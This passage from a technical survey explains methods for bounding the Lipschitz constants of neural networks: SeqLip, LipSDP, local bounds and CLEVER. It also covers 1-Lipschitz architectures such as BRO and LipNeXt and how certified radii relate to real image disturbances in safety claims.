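SeqLip, also by Scaman and Virmaux, reduces the misalignment error by looking at two neighbouring matrices at a time. It splits the network at its activation layers and shares each inner matrix's stretching between the two pieces that contain it. For each piece, it finds the on/off pattern that gives the largest spectral norm, then multiplies these norms together. The diag(3, 1) and diag(1, 3) example has only one piece, so SeqLip returns the exact answer, 3.

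The search over patterns is still exponential. SeqLip can try every pattern for layers of up to about 20 units. For larger layers, Scaman and Virmaux use a greedy search, which may miss the worst pattern and return a number below the true maximum. The greedy result was within 1% of the exact one wherever they could compute both. For very large layers, they also approximate by keeping only the 200 largest singular values. The greedy figures are not proven bounds, so a safety engineer can't treat them as certificates, but they give a good idea of how loose the product bound is.

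### Semidefinite programming

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced a method called LipSDP that considers all the layers at once. It replaces each activation function with a simple inequality. If the input to a ReLU unit changes by Δy, its output changes by some amount Δz between 0 and Δy, so

Δz · (Δy − Δz) ≥ 0.

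LipSDP keeps this fact about each unit and discards everything else. It then looks for a number L and a non-negative weight λ for each unit such that

L²‖Δx‖² − ‖Δf‖² ≥ 2 × the sum over all units of λ · Δz · (Δy − Δz)

for every conceivable combination of changes, where Δx is the change in the network's input and Δf the change in its output. In a real network every term on the right is at least zero. The left side must then be at least zero too, which means that ‖Δf‖ ≤ L‖Δx‖, so L is a valid bound. Finding the smallest such L is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem for which standard solvers find the global minimum.

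In the example with diag(3, 1) and diag(1, 3), choose L = 3 and weights of 1 and 9 for the two units. The left side minus the right side is then

(3Δx₁ − Δz₁)² + 9(Δx₂ − Δz₂)²,

which can never be negative. LipSDP therefore proves the exact constant. If both units have to share one weight, the best choice is 5, and the bound rises to 5, which is still well below the product bound of 9.

Fazlyab and colleagues proposed two versions of LipSDP that trade accuracy against speed. LipSDP-Neuron has a weight for each unit, while LipSDP-Layer has only one for each layer. They also proposed LipSDP-Network, which adds weights for pairs of units and gave the tightest bounds.

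LipSDP-Network turned out to be wrong. In *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020) built a network with two hidden units that closely follows the cosine curve, so its Lipschitz constant is about 1. The conditions of LipSDP-Network hold for that network with any positive L, however small. The error comes from assuming, in the inequality for pairs of units, that two units with different inputs behave like two points on one curve. If the input to one ReLU unit rises from −1.5 to 0 and the input to another rises from 0 to 1, the first output does not change and the second rises by 1, which the inequality forbids. LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer don't use this inequality and remain valid. *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (2024) later supplied correct inequalities that link ReLU units. They tightened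 the bound for a small two-layer network but raised the computing time from 0.3 to 3.6 seconds.

Fazlyab and colleagues also concluded that the true constants of their digit classifiers were very close to a simple lower bound, the spectral norm of the product of the weight matrices. But this norm isn't a reliable lower bound for ReLU networks, because it treats every unit as active. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), it is 2, twice the true constant. Comparing an upper bound with it can therefore make the upper bound look tighter than it is.

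The evidence for LipSDP is better on two-layer networks. Wang and colleagues prove that LipSDP-Neuron's bound is at most √(π/2), or about 1.25, times the formal constant. No fast method can guarantee a smaller factor unless P = NP. Their program, GeoLIP, applies the same approach to the L-infinity norm, with a factor below 1.79. These guarantees don't cover the gap between the formal constant and the true one, or networks with more layers.

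### How far the tighter methods scale

The main obstacle is computing time. On a network with one hidden layer, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds for 500 units and 12 minutes for 3,000, about 140 times as long for six times as many units. The convolutional layer described above has 32,768 outputs, more than ten times the number of units in the largest of these networks.

Fazlyab and colleagues bounded the Lipschitz constant of a network with 50,000 units in 500 narrow hidden layers, which took about 12 minutes. They split the network into five-layer pieces, bounded each piece and multiplied the results. The product is a valid bound, but it can be loose because the changes that one piece amplifies most may not be the ones that the next piece amplifies most.

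Later work divides the problem into smaller parts with less loss of tightness. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) replaces LipSDP's one large matrix condition with an equivalent set of smaller ones, which is possible because each layer interacts directly only with its neighbours. This gives the same bound and saves the most time on deep networks. ECLipsE works through the layers in turn. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), its bounds are nearly as tight as LipSDP's in experiments, while a quicker version, ECLipsE-Fast, usually gives looser ones. Bounds from several newer variants often fall between those of ECLipsE and ECLipsE-Fast.

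Semidefinite programming still takes more computation than multiplying spectral norms. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes methods based on LipSDP as still much less scalable in general. *HiQ-Lip* (2025) instead combines quantum and classical computing to search for the worst activation pattern in the L-infinity norm. It targets the formal constant, so even a perfect search would include patterns that no input produces.

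### Bounds for one region

A local bound, which covers only the inputs near a given image, can be much tighter than a global bound because many units cannot switch on or off within a small region.

Fast-Lip, from 2018, bounds a ReLU network's Lipschitz constant within a region of inputs. As Luo and colleagues describe it, the method first computes a lower and an upper limit for the input of each ReLU unit across the region. A unit is always on if both limits are positive and always off if both are negative, so only the remaining units need worst-case treatment. Fast-Lip then limits each entry of the gradient, the list of slopes with respect to each pixel value, and combines these limits into a bound on the constant. RecurJac, published a year later, refines the limits recursively from layer to layer.

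In the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), when x is within 0.5 of 1, the first unit's input stays between 0.5 and 1.5, so the first unit is always on and the second is always off. The local bound in this region is 1, which is exact and which no method based on weights alone could give. Within 0.5 of x = 0.2, however, either unit could be on, and the bound returns to 2. A larger certified radius requires a larger region, which means more units that could be on or off and a looser bound.

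Semidefinite programs can use the same information. *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints* describes Local-LipSDP, which outperformed Fast-Lip on a random network with two hidden layers of 100 units. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) combines the layer-by-layer approach with separate slope limits for each unit. It gives strict upper bounds, which on small enough regions approach the slope of the network at a single point, the lowest value any local bound could reach.

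Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, compute the local constant exactly for the L1 and L-infinity norms. Their program, LipMIP, uses the same kind of yes-or-no variables as VHAGaR, so its running time can also grow exponentially, but stopping it early still gives a valid upper bound. They don't expect LipMIP to scale to the largest image classifiers. It is mainly useful for checking faster methods against exact values on small networks.

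### Estimates that certify nothing

Measuring a network's slope at particular inputs is much easier than finding its Lipschitz constant. The slope at any input can't exceed the constant, so the steepest slope found is a lower bound, but a certificate needs an upper bound.

The best-known estimate of this kind is CLEVER, also from 2018. It samples many points around an image, records the steepest slope in each batch, and fits an extreme value distribution to the results. It takes the distribution's upper end point as its estimate of the local Lipschitz constant. This is more careful than using the largest sampled slope, but it is still a statistical extrapolation. The fitted distribution may not reflect a narrow steep region that no sample reached.

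In *A domain-theoretic framework for robustness analysis of neural networks*, Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2023) warn that CLEVER can significantly underestimate a network's Lipschitz constant, and note that Jordan and Dimakis found inaccurate results even on small networks. They point out that an underestimate is more serious than an overestimate because it can make a certifier unsound.

The error can be large even in easy cases. Scaman and Virmaux trained a ten-layer network with only two inputs, so few that they could search a fine grid for the steepest slope. The grid search found a slope of 17.1, while simulated annealing, a standard random search method, found only 5.8. Using 5.8 as L would have given radii almost three times as large as the evidence allowed. A picture has thousands of inputs, too many for a grid search to check the result.

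### How loose the bounds are in practice

The true constant is at least as large as a lower estimate, so dividing an upper bound by that estimate gives the largest factor by which the bound could exceed the true constant. The table gives this ratio for networks tested by Scaman and Virmaux in the L2 norm and by Wang and colleagues in the L-infinity norm. MNIST is the set of handwritten digits mentioned earlier.

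| Network | Product bound | Tighter bound | Lower estimate | Looseness of product bound, at most | Looseness of tighter bound, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, 4 layers (L2) | 33.0 | 21.5 (SeqLip) | 6.56 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| Two inputs, 10 layers (L2) | 19,248 | 2,463 (SeqLip) | 17.1 | 1,126 | 144 |
| MNIST, convolutional, 4 layers (L2) | 174 | 86 (greedy SeqLip) | 25.5 | 6.8 | 3.4 |
| MNIST, convolutional, 7 layers (L2) | 12,141 | 3,629 (greedy SeqLip) | 43.6 | 278 | 83 |
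| MNIST, convolutional, 10 layers (L2) | 4.5 million | 820,000 (greedy SeqLip) | 107.8 | 41,700 | 7,600 |
| MNIST, dense, 2 layers, 16 units (L-infinity) | 579 | 185 (GeoLIP) | 175 | 3.3 | 1.06 |
| MNIST, dense, 2 layers, 256 units (L-infinity) | 2,697 | 425 (GeoLIP) | 307 | 8.8 | 1.4 |
| MNIST, dense, 8 layers of 64 units (L-infinity) | 82 million | 8,327 (GeoLIP) | 1,131 | 73,000 | 7.4 |

Some of these ratios are more reliable than others. With two inputs, the grid search comes very close to the true constant, so the bound at ten layers really is about 1,100 times too large. For the dense network with 16 units, Wang and colleagues could also try every activation pattern, and the formal constant matched the steepest slope in their sample. The true constant is therefore 175, and GeoLIP's bound is only 6% too high. The convolutional ratios are less certain because their lower estimates come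 from simulated annealing, which Scaman and Virmaux think probably fell well short, and the greedy SeqLip figures aren't proven bounds.

Depth is clearly the main reason the product bound is loose. The bound is less than 10 times too large for all the networks with two or four layers, but thousands or possibly tens of thousands of times too large for those with eight or ten. On the eight-layer network, the semidefinite bound is almost 10,000 times smaller than the product bound and at most 7.4 times too large. Certified radii could therefore still be as small as about a seventh of what the true constant would give, even though this network is much smaller than a modern image classifier.

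For larger networks, nobody knows how loose the product bound is. Scaman and Virmaux calculated a product bound of 36 million for the 2012 image classifier AlexNet, and greedy SeqLip reduced it to about 5.5 million. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, certifying a picture at ε = 36/255 with the product bound would require a margin of more than 7 million. With two classes, a margin of about 4.6 gives a softmax confidence of 99%. Scaman and Virmaux suspect that the true constant is far below both 36 million and 5.5 million but leave the question open.

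### Why self-attention has no global constant

All the methods above assume that each layer has a finite Lipschitz constant, but self-attention, the central operation in transformers, does not have one. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and represents each as a list of numbers called a token. A self-attention layer then applies a linear transformation to the tokens and replaces each one with a weighted average of the results. The weights are a softmax of the dot products between tokens, so the input determines both the weights and the values being averaged.

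A small case shows the effect. Take three tokens of one number each, with values t, a and −a, and leave out the linear transformations. The layer's output for the first token is the average of t, a and −a, with weights proportional to e^(t²), e^(ta) and e^(−ta). At t = 0 the three weights are equal and the output is 0. If t rises slightly, the weight moves from −a to a, and the output changes at a rate of

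(1 + 2a²) / 3.

This slope is 1 when a = 1, 67 when a = 10, and about 6,700 when a = 100. It grows without limit as a increases, so no single number bounds it for all inputs. Luo and colleagues credit the general result to Kim and colleagues, who proved it in 2021.

Pixel values have fixed limits, so the Lipschitz constant over all valid images can still be finite. A bound must then account for the size of the inputs reaching each attention layer. Luo and colleagues report one such formula, which Castin and colleagues derived in 2024. For large inputs, it grows roughly with the square of the input size and the square root of the number of tokens. With 64 tokens and weight matrices whose relevant norms are all 1, the formula gives about 31 for inputs of size up to 1 and about 2,800 for inputs of size up to 10. Each figure is for a single attention layer, and a product bound would multiply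 such figures across the network.

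## Can networks be built so that the bound is tight?

The methods above bound the Lipschitz constant of a network that is already trained. An engineer who controls the training can instead give every layer a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The product bound is then also 1, however deep the network is, and the certified radius in the L2 norm is the margin divided by √2. Certifying an image with such a 1-Lipschitz network requires only one ordinary prediction, from which the margin is computed.

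### Why orthogonal layers waste less

A bound of 1 can still be loose. The earlier example had two layers with weights diag(3, 1) and diag(1, 3), and its product bound was 9 while its true constant was 3. Dividing each matrix by its spectral norm gives diag(1, 1/3) and diag(1/3, 1). The product bound falls to 1, but the true constant falls to 1/3, so the bound is still three times too large. The margins also shrink ninefold, so every certified radius is unchanged.

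The bound is loose because layers shrink some directions. A change that loses 10% of its size at each of 20 layers reaches the scores at 12% of its original size, but the bound allows for 100%. An orthogonal matrix avoids this loss. It only rotates or reflects its input, so ‖Wx‖ = ‖x‖ for every x, and all its singular values equal 1. Orthogonal layers can't be misaligned, because none stretches one direction more than another.

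Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, considered networks with one output and weight matrices whose spectral norms are at most 1. They showed that if such a network's gradient has norm 1 almost everywhere, one can make every weight matrix orthogonal, with all singular values equal to 1, without changing the function.

### Activations that preserve changes

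ReLU also loosens the bound, because it maps all negative inputs to 0 and so erases the differences between them. For example, a network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer maps x to the pair (x, −x) and has a Lipschitz constant of √2. The last layer adds the two ReLU outputs and also has a constant of √2. The product bound is therefore 2, although |x| has a constant of 1. Scaling both layers down to a constant of 1 makes the network compute |x|/2, which has half the slope.

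Anil and colleagues proved a general version of this. Suppose a single-output network has weight matrices with spectral norms of at most 1 and an activation function that acts on each number separately and never decreases. If the network's slope is 1 almost everywhere, the network must be linear. In their experiments, most units stayed active in ReLU networks trained under the constraint, which made the networks less able to represent nonlinear functions.

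Their alternative, GroupSort, divides a layer's numbers into groups and sorts each group. The version with groups of two, MaxMin, turns both (2, 5) and (5, 2) into (5, 2). Sorting only rearranges numbers, so it preserves the size of small changes. MaxMin can compute |x| with no waste:

1. The first layer turns x into (x/√2, −x/√2).
2. MaxMin puts the larger number first, which gives (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2).
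3. The last layer subtracts the second number from the first and divides by √2, which gives |x|.

Each step has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. Most 1-Lipschitz networks use MaxMin because sorting a whole layer at once is no more expressive and often makes training harder.

### Penalizing weights that are not orthogonal

Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, add a penalty to the training objective for each weight matrix W:

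(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²

I is the identity matrix, the norm term is the sum of the squared entries, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero only if WᵀW = I, which for a square matrix means that W is orthogonal. Brau and colleagues point out that, with the right step size, a gradient step on this penalty is also a step of a classical algorithm for making a matrix orthogonal. Each step replaces every singular value s with s(3 − s²)/2, so repeated steps take 0.5 to 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999.

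In practice, there is time for only a few such steps after each training update, and the classification objective keeps moving the weights away from orthogonality. The layers end up only nearly orthogonal, which isn't enough for a certificate that assumes L = 1. If 20 layers each have a constant of 1.05, the product bound is about 2.65. The engineer must therefore bound the constant of each trained layer and use the product of those bounds. Leino and colleagues' GloRo Nets similarly estimate the layers' constants during training and include them in the training objective.

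### Building orthogonality into the weights

Parameterization makes the penalty unnecessary. Training adjusts a matrix θ of unrestricted numbers, and a fixed formula converts θ into the weights W that the network uses. The formula gives a valid W for any θ. One such formula, the Cayley transform, works like this:

1. Compute A = θ − θᵀ. Transposing A only changes its sign, so Aᵀ = −A.
2. Compute W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹. The inverse always exists, because a real matrix with Aᵀ = −A cannot have −1 as an eigenvalue.
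3. To check that W is orthogonal, note that transposition swaps I + A and I − A, so Wᵀ = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A). The factors commute, so everything in WᵀW cancels and leaves I.

For example, if θ has the rows (2, 0.9) and (0.4, −1), then A has the rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0), and W has the rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). This W is a rotation by about 53 degrees, and it remains a rotation however gradient descent changes the four numbers in θ. After training, the engineer can compute W once and store it, so a dense layer runs as fast as an unconstrained one.

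Convolutions are harder to make orthogonal, because a convolution with orthogonal filters is not necessarily orthogonal. One solution uses the Fourier transform, which splits a convolution that wraps around the picture's edges into one small matrix for each spatial frequency. The Cayley transform makes each matrix orthogonal, and an inverse Fourier transform returns the result to pixels. The layer needs both Fourier transforms for every picture, even after training.

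Other layers use different formulas, and Brau and colleagues collect most of them in one table. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced BRO and compared it with SOC and LOT.

| Layer | How it works | Orthogonal? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | Divides each column of θ by a number large enough to keep the spectral norm at or below 1 | Not exactly, but nearly so after training | Can shrink some directions |
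| BCOP | Makes several small matrices orthogonal by repeated correction and combines them into a convolution | Yes, apart from approximation error | Needs many steps during training |
| SOC | Takes the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ, using the first terms of an infinite series | Yes, apart from the missing terms | Repeats the series calculation for every picture |
| LOT | Computes θ(θᵀθ)^(−1/2) | Yes, if the iterative square root converges | Slow to train and sometimes unstable |
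| BRO | Computes the reflection I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ | Yes | One layer can't represent every orthogonal matrix |
| SLL | Subtracts a scaled ReLU term from the layer's own input | No, but its constant is at most 1 | Is not a linear layer, so one can't swap it in for an ordinary convolution |

SLL also solves the problem of residual blocks, whose constant is normally bounded by 1 plus the constant of the layers inside. It belongs to a family of layers of the form

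x − τ · Wᵀ · ReLU(Wx + b),

which have a constant of at most 1 if τ lies between 0 and 2/‖W‖². With a single input, W = 1, b = 0 and τ = 2, the layer computes x − 2·ReLU(x), which equals −|x|. Its slope is 1 on one side of zero and −1 on the other, so its constant is 1, whereas the usual rule for residual blocks gives 3.

Unlike LOT, BRO needs no iterative approximation. Lai and colleagues found that LOT's layers could lose their orthogonality under a common way of choosing the starting weights, even in 64-bit arithmetic. BRO also saves computation by using a θ with fewer columns than rows. Speed matters less now that software libraries provide efficient versions of these layers. *Orthogonium* (2025) reports a slowdown of about 10% compared with unconstrained convolutions on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

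### Training directly on orthogonal matrices

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, drop the conversion formula and change the training algorithm itself. The weights start as orthogonal matrices, and each update multiplies them by another orthogonal matrix, so the result is always orthogonal. The update has the form

new W = W · exp(Δ),

where Δ is a small matrix with Δᵀ = −Δ that the algorithm computes from the gradient. The exponential of such a matrix is always orthogonal.

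Matrix exponentials take a lot of computation, but large networks are trained in small steps, and a small Δ needs only the first few terms of the series. For the smallest steps, LipNeXt uses I + Δ + Δ²/2. In two dimensions, a rotation by 0.03 radians computed this way changes lengths by about one part in ten million. These errors add up over many steps, so after each pass through the training data the algorithm replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

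This approach works on matrices, and Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent for convolution filters, so LipNeXt has no convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a filter acting on one channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves the size of every change only if it has a single non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the picture, possibly reversing its sign. So LipNeXt shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, in four directions, and uses orthogonal matrices to mix the channels at each position. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, removing the shifts cut certified robust accuracy at ε = 36/255 from 73.2% to 53.6%. Shifting every channel instead of a quarter reduced it to 67.4%.

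The design makes much larger networks practical. On the same hardware, a LipNeXt with a billion parameters took 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet, compared with 10.5 minutes for BRONet, a network of 86 million parameters built from BRO layers. This is partly because LipNeXt can train in low-precision arithmetic, while BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers, which take more computation.

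### Training for a larger margin

A 1-Lipschitz network gives useful certificates only if its margins are large, so training has to minimize a loss that rewards large margins. The simplest choice is a hinge loss, which penalizes each training image by the amount its margin falls short of √2 · ε.

A smoother alternative subtracts an offset, typically √2 · ε, from the correct class's score before applying the usual cross-entropy loss, which penalizes low softmax confidence in the correct class. At ε = 36/255, this offset is about 0.20, so training treats the margin for the stop sign with scores of 0.60 and 0.26 as 0.14 instead of 0.34. The picture still contributes to the loss even though it is already certified at that ε. A temperature setting controls how quickly this contribution fades as the margin grows.

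Giving some pictures larger margins can leave others with smaller ones. If two pictures from different classes are a distance d apart, their certified radii can't add up to more than d. Lai and colleagues also argue that 1-Lipschitz networks have too little capacity to give every training picture a large margin. Their logit annealing loss therefore reduces the reward for margins that are already large, which leaves more capacity for other pictures.

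Training these networks for certified robustness can greatly reduce their clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images they classify correctly. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) trained one 1-Lipschitz architecture on CIFAR-10 with different settings of a single loss function. One setting gave 93.2% clean accuracy but 0% certified robust accuracy at ε = 36/255. Another gave 76.8% clean accuracy and 61.7% certified robust accuracy. No setting did well on both. In the first setting, the loss divided the scores by their spread, so it did not reward larger margins in absolute terms.

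This experiment shows that the 1-Lipschitz constraint doesn't by itself prevent high accuracy. The accuracy fell when training also had to produce large margins.

### Current results

The table gives results that Hu and colleagues report for LipNeXt and the closest competing models, including LiResNet, a residual network that penalizes large Lipschitz constants. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. All perturbation sizes are measured in the L2 norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1. "Extra data" means additional training pictures from an image generator.

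| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Extra data | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | AOL | 136 million | No | 71.6% | 64.0% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |
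| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 57.4% | 44.1% | 22.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68 million | No | 54.3% | 40.2% | 20.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 63.6% | 55.2% | 28.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 61.6% | 49.1% | 27.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 45.5% | 35.0% | 18.0% |
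| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet | 75 million | No | 41.2% | 29.0% | 12.1% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0% | 41.2% | – |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3% | 37.6% | – |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | – |
| ImageNet | LiResNet++ | 83 million | Yes | 49.0% | 38.3% | – |

LipNeXt has the highest certified robust accuracy at radius 36/255 on all four datasets, but much of its lead on CIFAR-10 comes from size. With 64 million parameters, it beats the similar-sized BRONet on CIFAR-10 by only 0.6 points. On ImageNet, the 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt is only half a point ahead of a BRONet that has less than a twentieth as many parameters but was trained with extra data.

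The ranking also depends on the perturbation size. Among the CIFAR-10 networks trained without extra data, AOL certifies the most images at 108/255, although its clean accuracy is more than 13 points below that of the larger LipNeXt. The larger LipNeXt also certifies fewer images than the smaller one at 108/255. The network that ranks best at 36/255 may therefore be the wrong choice for an application with larger perturbations.

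At ε = 1 on ImageNet, a separately trained LipNeXt with 2 billion parameters reached 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified robust accuracy. LiResNet, with 51 million parameters, reached 18.8% and 14.2%. Size helps at this radius. In tests on 400 of the ImageNet classes, making a 32-layer LipNeXt four times wider raised certified robust accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Doubling the depth from 64 to 128 layers did not improve it.

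### How much more data helps

Prach and Lampert argue that the main obstacle is limited training data. They trained networks on different-sized subsets of CIFAR-10, using the same total computation for each. Each doubling of the data added about five points of certified robust accuracy at radius 36/255. These gains must eventually shrink, since accuracy can't exceed 100%, and they did shrink on the easier task of classifying handwritten digits.

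Image generators can supply more training pictures, but these bring smaller gains. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, so a million would be 4.3 doublings, worth more than 20 points if the trend continued. When Prach and Lampert trained on up to a million generated pictures, the gains levelled off for networks of fixed size. They suggest that the pictures' lower quality may be part of the reason. For the LipNeXt with 256 million parameters, generated pictures raised certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by six points, from 73.2% to 79.2%.

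More capacity alone would not have closed the gap in Prach and Lampert's experiments. Their 1-Lipschitz networks could already fit the CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly, in one case with nearly all of them certified at ε = 1, but they did much worse on new images.

A further experiment suggests why new pictures are so hard. Prach and Lampert split the CIFAR-10 pictures into 3,072 independent patterns. The faintest 2,560, those that vary least from picture to picture, account for about 2% of the total variation. Using these alone, an ordinary network classified 85% of test pictures correctly, while a 1-Lipschitz network certified only 9%. Ordinary networks can rely on faint patterns that a small perturbation would erase, but a robust classifier has to use stronger patterns, which seem to need more examples to learn.

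They also prove that robust learning can require an extreme amount of data. In their construction, each input has many strong features, which determine the label through an arbitrary rule, and one faint feature that matches the label. An ordinary classifier can use the faint feature and be right every time. A robust classifier can't, so it has to learn the rule, and the number of examples it needs grows exponentially with the number of features. Photographs don't have such a contrived structure, so the theorem shows that robust learning can be this hard, but not that it is for road signs.

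### Is some looseness unavoidable?

The best certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the table is 81.7%, while ordinary networks exceed 95% clean accuracy. Leino (2023) notes in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* that perfectly robust classification is possible on standard datasets at the perturbation sizes researchers use. The gap could come from training, the networks or the Lipschitz method itself.

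Lipschitz certification can be exact. Suppose a two-class classifier has one score, positive for "stop" and negative for "not stop", whose size is the distance from the picture to the boundary between the classes. Moving the picture by some amount can't change the score by more than that, so the score has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and the certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary. Brau and colleagues describe networks, called signed-distance classifiers, that aim for this property.

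The idea extends to more classes if the predicted class's score is the distance to the nearest picture with a different class and every other class's score is zero. The difference between any two scores then has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the pairwise formula gives the exact radius. The single-constant formula would still divide by √2 and certify only 71% of that radius.

Leino proves that for any decision boundary a Lipschitz function can produce, some Lipschitz function has the same boundary and a certificate that identifies exactly the robust inputs. This strengthens the GloRo theorem, which covers only a finite set of images. But the proof doesn't provide a way to find that function through training.

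The usual networks can't represent such functions exactly. ReLU, MaxMin and the absolute value all produce piecewise-linear functions, which consist of flat pieces joined at edges, but the points at a fixed distance from a corner form a curve. Leino's example has two inputs and the score max(x₁, x₂), with the boundary where the score is zero. The Lipschitz constant is exactly 1, so the score at (0.8, 0.8) certifies a radius of 0.8. The nearest boundary point is the corner at (0, 0), which is 1.13 away, so the certificate is too small even though the Lipschitz constant is exact.

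The bound can be looser at corners in higher dimensions. With d inputs, the true distance in the same example can be √d times the certified radius. Leino also considers the cube of side ε next to the corner, where this score certifies no point at radius ε. By his formula, about 21% of the points in the cube are robust at that radius with two inputs, and more than 99% with ten.

More units can round off the corners. Two hidden units could represent the best boundary for Leino's two-dimensional dataset, but certifying nearly all of the data took about 200. Leino acknowledges that it is hard to know what this factor of 100 implies for photographs. He adds that training rounds the corners only near training pictures, so a network may fail to certify new pictures even where it is robust. That would fit Prach and Lampert's finding that certificates generalize poorly. He proposes smooth activation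 functions that also preserve the size of changes. LipNeXt has one curved operation, a final step that takes the square root of a sum of squares, but Hu and colleagues report no test of whether it makes the certificates tighter.

For the L-infinity norm, adding units to a standard network doesn't help. Zhang and colleagues, whose limit of 1/(2d) on the certified radius appeared earlier, also prove a limit on how accurately the networks they studied, whose activations act on each number separately, can compute the largest of d numbers between 0 and 1. However large the network, its error on some input is at least 1/2 − 1/(2d). Always answering 1/2 gives a maximum error of 1/2, so for 3,072 inputs the network's maximum error can be only slightly smaller than a constant's.

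Networks that sort or compare values can avoid this limit. MaxMin networks can compute the largest value, but some functions require depth proportional to the number of inputs. Another design uses units that measure the L-infinity distance between their input and a stored vector, and two layers of these are enough. Zhang and colleagues' SortNet includes both designs as special cases.

The outlook is better for the L2 norm. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb, 2025) proves that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function as closely as desired on a bounded region. Residual connections remove the difficulty with ReLU because they let the network compute the larger of two numbers, as x + ReLU(y − x). If the network is deep enough and has additional constrained linear layers between the residual blocks,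 d + 3 units per layer suffice for an input of d values, or 3,075 for an image of 3,072 values. The proof for networks without these additional layers leaves the first layer's weights unconstrained, whereas practical networks constrain them.

This covers a classifier with two classes and one score, including the exact signed-distance function. For several scores, Murari and colleagues show that similar networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function, but those networks may not be 1-Lipschitz themselves. An engineer could instead use a separate single-output network for each class, but then two scores could approach each other at twice the rate of the input change, so the certified radius would be only half the margin.

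## When is a certificate too weak to use?

Even a correct certificate is too weak for a safety claim if its radius is smaller than the disturbance the claim covers. Certificates with a large enough radius may still cover too few images, and a vehicle that ignores the rest may have no classification when it needs one.

### Converting a radius into grey levels

One step on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255 is a grey level. If every value in a picture of d values changes by g grey levels, the change has

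L2 size = (g / 255) · √d.

Solving for g converts a certified radius into a uniform change that an engineer can picture. (If the change is uneven, g is its root-mean-square size per value.)

A 32 × 32 colour picture has 3,072 values, so brightening all of it by one grey level has an L2 size of √3,072/255 (about 55.4/255), or 0.22. The usual benchmark radius is 36/255, or 0.141, which allows a uniform change of only about 0.65 grey levels. Even the smallest brightness shift that the camera can record therefore falls outside the radius. The radius does cover a one-level change to any 1,296 of the 3,072 values, or a 20-level change to the three colour values of one pixel.

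A brightness shift of 5 grey levels, which a small change in exposure could cause, has an L2 size of about 1.09, nearly eight times the certified radius of 0.141. The classifier may well cope with such a shift, but the certificate provides no evidence that it does. A simple fix for this disturbance is to subtract the picture's average brightness before classifying it. The subtraction cancels a uniform shift, unless some pixels are already fully black or white, and it never increases the L2 distance between two pictures, so the certified radii remain valid.

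A certificate is too weak to support a safety claim if its radius is smaller than the disturbance assumed in the claim, even if the radius exceeds the benchmark. The assurance case sketched earlier assumed camera noise of up to 0.5 in L2 size, which is about 2.3 grey levels per value. The stop sign's certified radius of 0.24 exceeds the benchmark but covers noise only up to 1.1 grey levels per value, so it does not support the claim.

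### Why resolution matters

Because of the √d in this formula, the same radius covers a smaller visible change in a larger picture.

| Picture | Values | Uniform change covered by a radius of 36/255 | Uniform change covered by a radius of 1 | L2 size of a 5-level brightness shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 1.29 levels | 9.1 levels | 0.55 |
| 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 0.65 levels | 4.6 levels | 1.09 |
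| 64 × 64, colour | 12,288 | 0.32 levels | 2.3 levels | 2.17 |
| 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 0.09 levels | 0.66 levels | 7.61 |

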